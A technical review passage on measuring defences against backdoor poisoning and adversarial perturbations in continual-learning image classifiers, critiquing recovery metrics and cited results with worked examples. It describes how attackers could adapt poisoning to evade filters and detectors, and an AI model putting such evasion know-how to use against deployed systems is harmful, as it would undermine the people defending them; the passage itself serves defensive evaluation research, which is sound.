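For a backdoor, the three accuracies in the recovery formula should be measured on images that carry the trigger, and the accuracy lost by adding the defence should be measured on unaltered images. Mixing the two can change the sign of the recovery figure. In another made-up example, an unattacked model scores 0.95 with or without the trigger. A backdoor lowers triggered accuracy to 0.05 and leaves clean accuracy at 0.95. With a defence, the attacked model scores 0.80 on triggered images and 0.85 on clean ones. If every test image carries the trigger, recovery is 83%. If only 10% of them do, recovery is −17%, because the defence lowers accuracy on the clean images that make up the other 90%.

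ASR cannot replace accuracy in the formula, since a defence can bring it close to zero without restoring the correct labels.

### When the ratio misleads

Recovery becomes unstable when the attack did little damage. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.95, attacked accuracy is 0.93 and defended accuracy is 0.91. Recovery is (0.91 − 0.93) / (0.95 − 0.93), or −100%, although the defence changed accuracy by only two points. If defended accuracy were 0.95 instead, recovery would be +100%. If chance moved the clean and attacked accuracies by up to one point each, the loss in the denominator could be anywhere from zero to four points.

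The ratio is meaningless when the attacked model scores higher than the clean one. When Pawlak and colleagues blurred both classes of one CIFAR-10 task, EWC's average accuracy was 18.2% in the clean run and 18.6% in the poisoned one. A defence that lowered accuracy from 18.6% to 17.8% would have a recovery of 200%.

Recovery can also exceed 100%, especially on an earlier task, when a defence reduces forgetting as well as blocking the attack. In a made-up example, task 1 ends at 0.62 in the clean run, 0.42 under attack and 0.72 under attack with the defence, so recovery is 0.30 / 0.20, or 150%. If the defended model scores 0.75 without an attack, the defence adds 0.13 even when nobody attacks. The attack still lowers the defended model's score by 0.03, but a recovery of 150% doesn't show this loss.

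These problems also affect averages. If one task has the 70% recovery of the first example and another has the −100% of the second, the mean recovery is −15%. Averaging the accuracies before taking the ratio gives 63%, because the task that lost more accuracy then counts for more. Both figures are valid, but if a paper reports only one, readers cannot work out the other without the underlying accuracies.

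### Covering a hidden trigger with a visible one

Umer and Polikar showed in 2021 that triggers too faint to see could defeat continual learners, but they left defences to future work. Umer proposed one in a 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Adversary Aware Continual Learning*, and a 2024 journal article with the same title also describes it. In this defence, the developer also teaches the model a random, visible pattern during training. This decoy should overpower the attacker's faint trigger because it is a stronger signal.

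The method is meant to classify poisoned images correctly rather than find and remove them, so the right test is triggered accuracy. The developer does not need to know which task or class the attacker is targeting, or the shape, size or location of the trigger.

Umer tested the method on learners that replay stored or generated images, using versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both abstracts describe the gain in robustness as considerable, but neither gives clean, attacked or defended accuracy for earlier and later target tasks. These figures matter because a developer who does not know whether an attack is under way has to train with the decoy anyway, so any loss of clean accuracy affects every learner that uses it. Later training could also make the model forget the decoy, the trigger or both, so a defence might work just after the poisoned task but fail several tasks later, or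 the reverse.

### Filtering the data when every task may be poisoned

Lin and colleagues' defence removes suspicious images before the model learns from them. It starts from a large pretrained image network, which stays frozen, and adds a small network, called an expert, for each task. It also freezes each expert once its task is over. This prevents forgetting, but it would also preserve any backdoor the expert had learned. The defence therefore has to catch poisoned images while the task is being learned, which it does in three steps.

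- **Filtering.** The defence sets aside any image whose label does not belong to the current task. It then splits the images of each class into two groups by their features, the numbers that the frozen network computes from an image. Images that share a trigger should resemble one another, so it keeps the more varied group and sets the more compact one aside.
- **Selective relabelling.** The new expert trains on the images that the filter kept. For each image set aside, the most confident expert then proposes a label. The image returns to the training data only if learning that label would change the classifier in nearly the same direction as a typical image of the class would.
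- **Choice of expert.** At test time, the model has no task label, so it uses the expert whose stored class averages lie closest to the image's features. Choosing the most confident expert instead would help an attacker, because a trigger tends to make the expert that learned it very confident.

The filter splits most classes, whether or not they are poisoned. The exceptions are very small classes and most classes that divide fairly evenly. Some clean images will therefore end up in the compact group, which is one way the defence could reduce accuracy without an attack.

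Lin and colleagues tested the defence against three backdoors, including the latent backdoor from Guo and colleagues, and poisoned 5% of the images in every task. The table gives the worst of the three results for each measure, in percent. Each figure is an average over tasks, measured after the last stage of training.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no attack | Lowest clean accuracy under attack | Highest ASR |
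|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 99.30 | 99.02 | 0.51 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 93.20 | 90.94 | 0.45 |
| Split Tiny ImageNet | 93.45 | 91.19 | 1.20 |

Both accuracy columns come from the defended model. The gap between them, at most 2.3 points, is the damage to ordinary inputs that the defence fails to prevent. The gap does not show how much the defence itself lowers accuracy, because that would require a comparison with the same model trained on clean data without the defence.

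A third run comes from one of the paper's ablations, which are tests that remove or add one component at a time. On CIFAR-100, under a backdoor that uses a small white square, the model without the defence had a clean accuracy of 89.87% and an ASR of 27.54%. With the defence, clean accuracy was 91.16% and ASR was 0.08%. These figures are averages over three seeds, while those in the table above come from a single seed.

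The fourth run, of the undefended model on clean data, is still missing, and the recovery estimate depends heavily on it. If that model would have scored 93.20%, the same as the defended one, the defence recovered 39% of the clean accuracy lost to the attack. If it would have scored 92%, recovery was 61%. Recovery on triggered images is also unknown, because the paper reports ASR but not accuracy on those images.

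The comparison with other learners can't fill the gap. All used the same pretrained network, but the defended learner trained on each task's data six times and the others apparently only once. Some of the comparison runs also look badly matched. The replay method DER++ scored 39.81% when trained on clean CIFAR-100 and 61.78% under the latent backdoor. Poisoning 5% of the images is unlikely to improve accuracy by 22 points, so either the two runs differed in something else or the results vary greatly from seed to seed.

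A second ablation adds the components one at a time. The two disagree about relabelling:

| Experiment on CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Adding components* | | |
| Filtering only | 55.68 | 3.22 |
| + first round of training on the kept images | 61.78 | 1.19 |
| + relabelling | 90.67 | 1.47 |
| + choice of expert by distance | 90.21 | 0.07 |
| *Removing components* | | |
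| Full defence | 91.16 | 0.08 |
| Full defence without relabelling | 91.36 | 0.14 |

Relabelling raised clean accuracy by 28.9 points in the first experiment, but removing it from the full defence made no clear difference in the second. Lin and colleagues attribute the low score for filtering alone to the clean images that the filter discards, but the full defence without relabelling discards them too and scored 91.36%. A more likely explanation is that relabelling and choosing the expert by distance solve much the same problem. Without relabelling, the model may often pick the wrong expert when it chooses by confidence, and choosing by distance corrects this. If so, the value of relabelling depends on which other components the defence includes.

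The choice of expert mainly affected ASR, which fell from 1.47% to 0.07% while clean accuracy fell by half a point. On CIFAR-10, loosening the relabelling rule to admit images that matched their proposed class less closely raised ASR from nearly zero to 2.70% and slightly lowered clean accuracy.

### Detecting a poisoned task and skipping it

Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence against attacks that poison most or all of a task, where filtering out poisoned images would leave little to learn from. The developer saves the model before each task, trains on the task and then checks for poison. If the check flags the task, the developer restores the saved model and moves on to the next task.

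The check measures how much the task changed the network. It runs the task's images through the model before and after training, averages the activity in each layer and calculates the distance between the two averages. It then adds up these distances from the first layer to the last. The total rises faster for poisoned tasks than for clean ones. To set the alarm threshold, the developer repeats the measurement with several random seeds on one early task, which has to be clean.

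Pawlak and colleagues tested the check on CIFAR-100 tasks of ten classes. With the threshold at the highest value seen on the clean task, the check caught 80% of tasks where the attacker had blurred every class and 60% of those with half the classes blurred. It passed 97.8% of clean tasks. Lowering the threshold slightly, to the 90th percentile of the clean values, raised the detection rates to 85% and 70% without adding false alarms.

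The paper reports that the first threshold has an overall accuracy of 92.3% against the full blur and 86.2% against the half blur. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how many tasks were poisoned. The paper puts the share at 8%, in which case a detector that never raised an alarm would be 92% accurate, better than the half-blur result. But the detection rates almost exactly fit a mix of 20 poisoned tasks and 45 clean ones. With that mix, a detector that never raised an alarm would be only 69% accurate, so the check does much better than the stated share suggests.

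The share of poisoned tasks also affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose that 8 of every 100 tasks were poisoned, each with half its classes blurred. At the rates above, the check would catch about five of them, miss three and raise about two false alarms. Its accuracy would be about 95%, only three points better than accepting every task, even though it would stop most of the attacks. With the most sensitive threshold tested, it would catch about six poisoned tasks but also discard about 18 clean ones.

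Pawlak and colleagues report no accuracy after a rollback, and detection rates do not show how much accuracy the defence recovers. The last column below gives a rough estimate based on their results for undefended LwF on CIFAR-10. It assumes that the check always catches the poisoned task and the other four tasks return to their accuracy in the clean run. In the class-incremental setting, a model that has skipped task 3 never predicts "deer" or "dog", so it scores zero on that task.

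| Final accuracy (%) | Clean run | One class blurred | Both classes blurred | After rollback (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1 and 2 | 62.3 | 43.8 | 59.1 | 62.3 |
| Task 3 (poisoned) | 50.2 | 41.9 | 39.9 | 0 |
| Tasks 4 and 5 | 63.9 | 50.2 | 65.4 | 63.9 |
| All five tasks | 60.5 | 46.0 | 57.8 | 50.5 |

Against the one-class blur, rollback would recover about 31% of the average loss. Against the two-class blur, it would lower average accuracy by another seven points, a recovery of about −270%. Rollback lowers accuracy on task 3 more than the attack did, because a model trained on blurred deer and dogs still recognises some sharp ones. The actual results might be somewhat better, because a model that skips a task has fewer classes to confuse and one fewer round of training that could cause forgetting.

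Average accuracy doesn't show which tasks are lost, and a developer may value some tasks more than others. A developer who cares most about aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats would accept the loss of task 3 to protect them, and one who can get clean photographs of deer and dogs later could roll back now and learn the task then. A false alarm on this sequence would lower average accuracy by about ten points with no benefit, so the harm done by the defence depends mostly on how often it raises false alarms.

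### When no defence can succeed

Skipping poisoned tasks cannot work if the attacker poisons nearly all of them. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove that in some such cases no regularization-based method can guarantee success. In their theorem, the defender chooses the regularization penalty. The attacker knows the current model and the current data, and poisons a number of tasks that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Success means that the model's error approaches the lowest possible value as the number of tasks grows. The theorem names two kinds of attack for which nobody can guarantee this:

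- The poison shifts the data in a consistent direction, even by a limited amount.
- The poison is random noise that averages to zero, but its variance grows at least as fast as the number of tasks.

The proof uses a very simple learner, which estimates a single number w* from one noisy measurement per task. Each update is a weighted average of the old estimate and the new measurement:

wₜ = cₜ wₜ₋₁ + (1 − cₜ)(yₜ + Δ)

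Here yₜ is the true measurement, Δ is the amount that the attacker adds to every task, and cₜ is a weight between 0 and 1. A stronger penalty means a larger cₜ. After T tasks, the average error is

Δ + (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T)(w₀ − w* − Δ)

where w₀ is the starting estimate. If the product of the weights shrinks to zero, the error approaches Δ. If it does not, the learner never fully corrects its starting estimate and would fail even without an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the true value is 10, the learner starts at 0, the attacker adds 2 to every measurement and each weight is 0.5. Ignoring the noise, the estimates are 6, 9, 10.5 and 11.25, and they approach 12. The defender can't detect this, because the data look exactly like honest measurements of a quantity whose value is 12.

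Averaging T measurements reduces the variance of random noise by at most a factor of T. If the variance of the attacker's noise grows as fast as T, the remaining error never shrinks to zero.

Hu and Duan's summary that "no defense succeeds" against such attacks is broader than the theorem. The theorem is that, for some problems, no regularization-based method can guarantee success, and the proof assumes an attacker who poisons every task. It does not cover replay or separate experts, so it does not conflict with Lin and colleagues' results, where every task contained poison but 95% of the images in each were clean and the filter could use them for comparison. A method can also miss the lowest possible error without losing most of its accuracy. In the example above, the final error is 2 however long training lasts, and whether that matters depends on what the estimate is used for.

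Hu and Duan also design defences for two easier cases. In one, the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, however long the sequence, so the defender can look for unusual updates. A large update may come from a poisoned task or from a clean one that is correcting earlier poison, so their check compares the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. An alarm does not show which of the two tasks was poisoned, so the defender discards both updates. For linear regression with poisoned labels, they prove that the error still shrinks to zero as the sequence grows.

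They divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks each and poisoned ten at random. The check caught all ten on both datasets, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy stayed close to that of a run without an attack. Discarding two updates per alarm loses little accuracy here. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the same classes must recur across its 100 tasks, and the learner can pick up from a later task what it missed. In the five-task sequence of the running example, the same rule could remove four of the ten classes. Their plots show a clean run, attacked runs and a defended run under attack, but no defended run without an attack, so the defence's effect on accuracy when there is no attack is unknown.

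In the other easier case, the attacker adds limited, zero-mean noise to many tasks. The defender cannot discard all of those tasks, so the defence strengthens the penalty for the data features through which noise does the most harm. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose faster with this defence than with EWC alone. The ranking of undefended methods also changed with the attack. iCaRL, a replay method, did better than EWC when ten tasks were poisoned with shifted data, because its stored clean images limited the drift. Under frequent noise, it did clearly worse than EWC.

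### Attackers who know about the defence

Recovery measured against existing attacks may not hold once attackers learn which defence is in use and adapt to evade it. Suppose the defence in the first example, which raises accuracy from 0.45 to 0.80, works by detecting large changes in the model. The attacker switches to a subtler attack that lowers accuracy to 0.70 and goes undetected. Recovery from this attack is zero, but the defence has still helped by forcing the attacker to give up the stronger one. Measured from the worst undefended accuracy to the worst defended accuracy, recovery is (0.70 − 0.45) / (0.95 − 0.45), or 50%, compared with 70% for the original attack.

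None of the image experiments described here tested an attack designed to evade the defence. According to the abstracts of the dissertation and the article on the decoy, the developer needs no knowledge of the attacker, but neither abstract mentions a test in which the attacker knows about the decoy. The method relies on the hidden trigger being weaker than the visible pattern, so the obvious test is to strengthen the trigger. That might also make the trigger visible, in which case the defence would at least have made the attack easier to notice.

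Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover attackers who manipulate the features to avoid the filter, but a simpler attack might also work. In one of their diagnostic experiments, the attacker labelled every poisoned image 0, a class that appears only in the first of the five tasks. In the other four tasks, the defence could find all the poison just by checking whether each label belonged to the task. If the main experiments also used a single label throughout, this check alone would catch the poison in nine of the ten CIFAR-100 tasks and 19 of the 20 Tiny ImageNet tasks. An attacker who knew this would choose a false label from the current task. Testing with such labels would show how much of the low ASR is due to the defence's more sophisticated steps.

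The attacker in Pawlak and colleagues' experiments does not try to avoid detection. One that did might use the half-class blur, which was harder to detect than the full blur and, on CIFAR-10, did more damage overall. Pawlak and colleagues also expect milder corruption to be harder to detect, but they did not measure how much damage an attacker could do while staying below the alarm threshold.

Hu and Duan come closest to including an informed attacker, at least in theory. For linear regression, they prove that poison too weak to set off their check cannot stop the error from shrinking to zero, as long as the number of poisoned tasks stays fixed. Their defence against frequent noise is the solution to a game in which the attacker chooses the most harmful noise within a budget and the defender sets the penalty expecting this. But the game requires the noise to average to zero. An attacker who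 ignored that rule could shift the data in the same direction at every task, and no choice of penalty can guarantee success against that attack.

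## What does resistance to test-time perturbations cost in clean accuracy and forgetting?

Training a continual learner to resist test-time perturbations usually makes it less accurate on unaltered inputs and quicker to forget them. The size of the loss depends heavily on the setting. In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2025), Mi, Tang and colleagues added a standard defence to four replay methods on split CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by 17 to 36 points in the class-incremental setting and by 4 to 14 points in the task-incremental one. Robust accuracy rose from near zero, but by much less than in a model trained on all the classes at once.

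### Training on perturbed images

The defence was adversarial training, which replaces each training image with a perturbed version that the current model is likely to get wrong:

minimise over θ: the average over images of [ max loss(θ; x + δ, y), taken over all δ no larger than ε ]

Here x is an image, y its true label, δ the perturbation, ε its budget and θ the model's parameters. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. For each image, the developer runs the attacker's search, then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. With a replay learner, the developer does this for stored images as well as new ones.

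A continual learner trained to resist perturbations must retain both the correct labels for old tasks and the stability of those labels when the pixels change slightly. Later training can erase either. Khan and colleagues had already found that both old and current tasks were vulnerable to perturbation attacks. In *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2023) found that simple combinations of incremental learning and adversarial training create a conflict between acquiring new knowledge and preserving old knowledge.

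Mi and colleagues trace part of the conflict to the perturbed images. In the running example, suppose the model is learning ships and lorries in task 5. The search may perturb a ship so that the model gives a higher score to "aeroplane", a class from task 1. Training then pushes the "aeroplane" score down harder than it would for an ordinary ship, and the model becomes less likely to use that label for real aeroplanes. In a 2023 preprint of the same paper, they add that perturbing only the stored images reduces forgetting, while perturbing all the images speeds it up.

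### Two accuracy matrices

An evaluator keeps one accuracy matrix for clean inputs and another for perturbed ones. Let r(k, j) be the robust accuracy on task j after training on task k, with the attack and its budget fixed throughout. The evaluator should compute new perturbations at every stage, because each stage produces a different model. Robust forgetting is the drop in r from its earlier best, calculated the same way as ordinary forgetting.

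Some of this loss is ordinary forgetting, since a model that no longer recognises aeroplanes will not recognise perturbed ones either. Dividing r(k, j) by the clean accuracy a(k, j) gives roughly the share of correct answers that survive the attack. In this made-up example, most of the loss is in stability:

| Task 1 tested after | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive |
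|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Task 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Clean forgetting is 0.10 and robust forgetting is 0.40. If two thirds of the correct answers had still remained correct under attack after task 5, robust accuracy would have been 0.53, so forgotten labels explain only about 0.07 of the 0.40 drop in robust accuracy.

### Clean loss, added forgetting and the gap to joint training

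Mi and colleagues report final average accuracy and mean forgetting for both kinds of input. They then compare each learner with and without adversarial training (AT):

clean loss = clean accuracy without AT − clean accuracy with AT

added forgetting = clean forgetting with AT − clean forgetting without AT

robustness gap = (rise in robust accuracy from AT in joint training) − (rise in robust accuracy from AT in the continual learner)

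The three measures are called clean relative decrease, forgetting relative increase and robust relative decrease. Despite the word "relative", all three are differences in percentage points. Clean relative decrease is the same quantity as the clean accuracy lost by using a backdoor defence.

The table shows their results for experience replay (ER), which stores randomly chosen old images. The test attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), the step-by-step search described earlier, with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. All figures are percentages or percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

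| Setting | Stored images | AT | Clean accuracy | Clean forgetting | Robust accuracy | Robust forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 200 | No | 48.80 | 60.00 | 0.27 | 12.60 |
| Class-incremental | 200 | Yes | 28.18 | 80.58 | 17.86 | 69.58 |
| Class-incremental | 5,120 | No | 83.34 | 15.35 | 0.08 | 13.65 |
| Class-incremental | 5,120 | Yes | 61.88 | 37.72 | 27.28 | 41.66 |
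| Task-incremental | 200 | No | 92.89 | 5.00 | 0.01 | 13.78 |
| Task-incremental | 200 | Yes | 84.49 | 10.23 | 44.30 | 36.89 |
| Task-incremental | 5,120 | No | 96.84 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 21.83 |
| Task-incremental | 5,120 | Yes | 91.24 | 2.56 | 56.59 | 19.34 |

With 200 stored images, clean accuracy falls by 20.6 points in the class-incremental setting and 8.4 in the task-incremental setting, while forgetting rises by 20.6 and 5.2 points respectively. Mi and colleagues publish only the averages across the two settings, 14.51 points for accuracy and 12.91 for forgetting, which aren't representative of either setting.

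Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy when the same network learned all ten classes together, from 91.81% to 79.33%, a loss of 12.5 points. Sequential training therefore accounts for about 8 points of the 20.6-point loss. With a larger buffer of 5,120 images, the loss was no smaller in points (21.5), but it fell from 42% to 26% of the original accuracy.

Joint training with the defence reached a robust accuracy of 50.93% in the class-incremental setting and 74.63% in the task-incremental setting. The robustness gap for ER with 200 images is therefore 33.3 and 30.3 points, respectively. Not all of the paper's average gaps match its formula. For ER with 5,120 images, the accuracies in the table give 20.9 points, but the paper lists 18.80.

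Robust forgetting, like ordinary forgetting, can be low because a learner had little to lose. In the class-incremental setting with 200 images, the undefended learner's robust forgetting is only 12.6 points, compared with 69.6 for the defended one, because the undefended learner had almost no robustness to begin with. The defended learner's final robust accuracy of 17.86% is only 2.21 points higher than the 15.65% scored by a network with adversarial training and no protection against forgetting.

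Mi and colleagues' own method shows how far forgetting and robust accuracy can come apart. It lowers the scores of old classes during training, so that perturbed new images push less against them, and stores only images that are hard to attack. They added these parts one at a time to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the outputs for a clean image and its perturbed version. These are the class-incremental results with 200 stored images:

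| Version | Clean accuracy | Clean forgetting | Robust accuracy | Robust forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER with TRADES | 22.42 | 77.25 | 15.72 | 64.95 |
| + adjusted scores for old and current classes | 37.88 | 21.76 | 18.58 | 21.77 |
| + selective storage | 37.45 | 10.29 | 19.81 | 9.61 |
| + adjusted scores for future classes | 43.34 | 33.40 | 19.85 | 30.78 |

The version with selective storage and the final version have the same robust accuracy, although the final version forgets three times as much robustness. The version with selective storage had little robustness to lose. Its robust accuracy averages 19.81% over five tasks, so the first four ended at no more than 24.8% on average. Adding back the 9.61 points of forgetting puts their earlier best at no more than 34.4%, compared with at least 65% for TRADES alone. A developer choosing by robust forgetting would pick selective storage,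 even though the final version is as robust and has 5.9 points more clean accuracy.

### When a weak attack makes a learner look robust

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, since a better attack might find errors that the one in use missed. Each PGD step follows the gradient, the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the gradients are misleading, the attack moves in the wrong direction and the model looks more robust than it is. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation.

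Mi and colleagues describe a form of it specific to continual learning. A learner with few stored images overfits to them, and its gradients point in different directions from those of a jointly trained robust model. The differences shrank when the buffer grew. Adversarial training uses the same gradients to perturb its images, so poor gradients can weaken training as well as test attacks, which may explain part of the robustness gap. But a difference in direction from another model does not by itself show that the test attack failed.

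Testing with other attacks gives more direct evidence. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which does not use gradients. For ER with adversarial training and 200 stored images, class-incremental robust accuracy was 17.86% under PGD and 16.94% under AutoAttack, so PGD overestimated robustness only slightly compared with AutoAttack. But in the supplement to *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, ER with TRADES has a "defense success rate" of 7.55% under RayS, a separate gradient-free attack. This is about half its 15.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. If the two measures count the same thing, even AutoAttack overestimated this learner's robustness.

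AutoAttack can also reduce accuracy less than PGD does. In the task-incremental setting on CIFAR-100, ER with adversarial training and 500 stored images scored 17.35% under PGD and 19.56% under AutoAttack, possibly because some of AutoAttack's searches target classes from other tasks, which a model with a task label cannot choose. Counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack would avoid having to decide which attack is stronger.

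The clearest case comes from Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*. Their main defence, input gradient regularization, penalises the size of the loss gradient instead of training on perturbed images. They combined it with several continual learning methods and with their own, double gradient projection (DGP). When DGP learns a new task, it restricts the change ΔW in each layer's parameters so that, approximately,

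X ΔW = 0 and (∂X/∂x) ΔW = 0

where X is the layer's input for images x from old tasks. The first condition preserves the model's outputs on those images, and the other preserves how the outputs respond to small changes in the pixels. An older method, gradient projection memory (GPM), uses only the first condition.

The table gives their results after ten tasks of permuted MNIST, averaged over five runs. Each cell contains average accuracy in percent, then backward transfer as a fraction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a single-step attack.

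| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 84.9 / −0.12 | 50.0 / −0.35 | 43.1 / −0.48 | 39.4 / −0.47 |
| GEM | 96.4 / −0.01 | 72.8 / −0.09 | 75.5 / −0.09 | 12.1 / −0.73 |
| GPM | 97.2 / −0.01 | 65.7 / −0.12 | 72.9 / −0.10 | 70.4 / −0.11 |
| DGP | 97.6 / −0.01 | 75.8 / −0.03 | 81.2 / −0.01 | 81.6 / −0.01 |

GEM, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's replay method, looks slightly more robust than GPM under FGSM and PGD but is 58 points worse under AutoAttack. AutoAttack found errors that the other two attacks missed, even though its perturbation budget (20/255) was smaller than FGSM's (25/255).

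GEM lost its robustness to earlier tasks as it trained on later ones, while its clean accuracy hardly changed. Its backward transfer under AutoAttack was −0.73, which means that robust accuracy on the first nine tasks averaged at least 73% just after the model learned each of them. Measured with PGD alone, the loss would have appeared to be 9 points.

Ru and colleagues' tables include no learner without the defence, so they do not show how much clean accuracy it loses. The perturbation budgets also favour a positive result. At more usual budgets, robustness on the current task collapsed within two or three further tasks for every method, including DGP, so Ru and colleagues reduced the budgets until DGP's advantage became clear.

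An evaluator can also weaken an attack by computing perturbations on an old version of the model. *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (2025) tests the final model on perturbations computed at earlier stages. This measures robustness to an attacker who has only an outdated copy of the model, not to one who has the current version.

### Certified robustness

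A certificate guarantees that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer, which avoids the problem of weak attacks. *SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) trains a continual learner to produce such guarantees. For every image, it calculates lower and upper bounds on each class's score when every pixel can move by up to ε. It certifies the answer if the true class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound. The calculated ranges are wider than the real ones, so certified accuracy can underestimate robustness but never overstate it.

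To limit forgetting, a second network, called a hypernetwork, generates separate parameters for each task from a short learned code. The learner stores no old images and, in the main experiments, receives the task label.

An experiment in the supplement to *SHIELD* suggests that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy. It compares training on CIFAR-100 with and without the part of the loss that uses these score ranges. With that part included, clean accuracy rose from 64.55% to 67.45%, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 56.58% to 63.08%, and backward transfer improved from −8.39 to −0.41 points. But the results cover only two seeds, and the training budget was small, at 0.005 (about 1.3/255). Krukowski and colleagues note that larger training budgets can lower clean accuracy.

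### Which results can be compared?

All three groups tested CIFAR-100 divided into ten tasks, with task labels and AutoAttack, so it is tempting to rank their results:

| Learner | AutoAttack budget | Stored images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mi and colleagues, ER with AT | 8/255 | 500 | 52.71 | 19.56 |
| Mi and colleagues, full method with TRADES | 8/255 | 2,000 | 62.01 | 35.36 |
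| Ru and colleagues, DGP | 2/255 | None | 48.0 or 67.2 | 36.6 |
| Krukowski and colleagues, full method | 2/255 | None | 67.45 | 63.08 |

Mi and colleagues' full method has nearly the same robust accuracy as DGP, but it was tested with a perturbation budget four times as large. Even an undefended learner can look fairly robust at a budget of 2/255. On Tiny ImageNet, an ordinary hypernetwork kept 46.37% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget, down from 63.83% on clean images. Mi and colleagues also used ResNet18, while the others used versions of the smaller AlexNet.

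The comparison between DGP and *SHIELD* is fairer, because the budget and the setting match, and a gap of 26 points is unlikely to come from the choice of network alone. The comparison of clean accuracy is less reliable. Krukowski and colleagues copied the DGP results from Ru and colleagues, whose CIFAR-100 table lists every method as more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, with DGP at 67.2% under FGSM and 48.0% on clean images. Krukowski and colleagues assumed the columns were reversed and swapped them. That is plausible, since an attack should not raise accuracy by 19 points, but Ru and colleagues' text describes DGP as slightly worse than GPM on clean images, which fits only the original order. *SHIELD*'s lead in clean accuracy is 0.25 points if the swap is correct and 19 points if it is not.

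The swap also left the backward transfer figures in place, and their units do not match. Krukowski and colleagues list −0.41 for their full method and −0.13 for DGP, and describe their basic version's backward transfer as slightly below DGP's. But DGP's value is a fraction, meaning a loss of 13 percentage points. If −0.41 were also a fraction, *SHIELD*'s accuracy on new tasks would have averaged more than 100%. It must therefore mean a loss of 0.41 points, so *SHIELD* forgot far less than DGP.

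The PGD results may not match either. On permuted MNIST without task labels, an undefended hypernetwork scored 93.97% on clean images, 89.16% under PGD and 12.02% under FGSM. With the same limit on perturbation size, 100 steps of PGD should do at least as much harm as FGSM's single step, so the PGD limit was probably much smaller. Ru and colleagues list two PGD values for these digits, 2/255 and 40/255, without saying which is the limit and which is the step size. Krukowski and colleagues may have mistaken one for the other.

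Results for the same defence vary widely with the setting. Without task labels, *SHIELD*'s accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 67.45% to 23.11% on clean images and from 63.08% to 15.17% under AutoAttack. The learner must then infer which task's parameters to use, and a wrong choice counts as an error.

Bunzel and Schwarte (2025), in *Evasion Attacks in Continual Learning*, tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in the class-incremental setting and report a "mean gain ~30%" against specific attacks, along with lower accuracy on clean images. It is unclear from the abstract whether the gain is in percentage points. If robust accuracy started at a hypothetical 20%, a gain of 30 points would bring it to 50%, while a relative gain of 30% would bring it only to 26%. Percentage points seem more likely, because undefended learners often score close to zero under PGD, where a 30% relative gain would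 hardly be worth reporting. But they also tested FGSM, which often leaves more accuracy to start from, so a relative gain is still possible. The abstract also gives no figure for the loss of clean accuracy, so readers cannot compare that loss with the gain in robustness.

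## When does one task's score misrepresent the robustness of the whole learner?

One task's score misrepresents the whole learner's robustness when the attack or the defence also changes accuracy on other tasks, or when the attacker could have chosen a different target. A defence that fully protects the attacked task can therefore still be the worse choice overall.

### Two defences and five tasks

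In this made-up example, a learner has a clean accuracy of 0.90 on each of five tasks. An attack on task 1 cuts its accuracy to 0.30 and does not affect the other four. The developer then tries two defences.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
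| Attack, defence X | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Attack, defence Y | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Defense X restores all of the accuracy that the attack removed on task 1, the target, and defense Y restores three quarters of it, so an evaluator who tested only task 1 would choose X. But X also lowers the learner's accuracy by 20 points on tasks 4 and 5, which the attack alone did not affect. X might protect old knowledge so strongly that the model learns new tasks badly. Across all tasks, Y has the higher mean and the higher lowest score.

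Now suppose the attacker targets task 5 instead, and accuracy on that task with Y is only 0.40. The developer could not have foreseen this from the table, because the only attacks it covers are on task 1.

### Every target against every tested task

To support a claim about the whole learner, the evaluator has to repeat the attack with each task as the target and test all the tasks each time. These are made-up results for Y after the last task:

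| Target | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Task 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Task 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Task 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Task 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | **0.40** |

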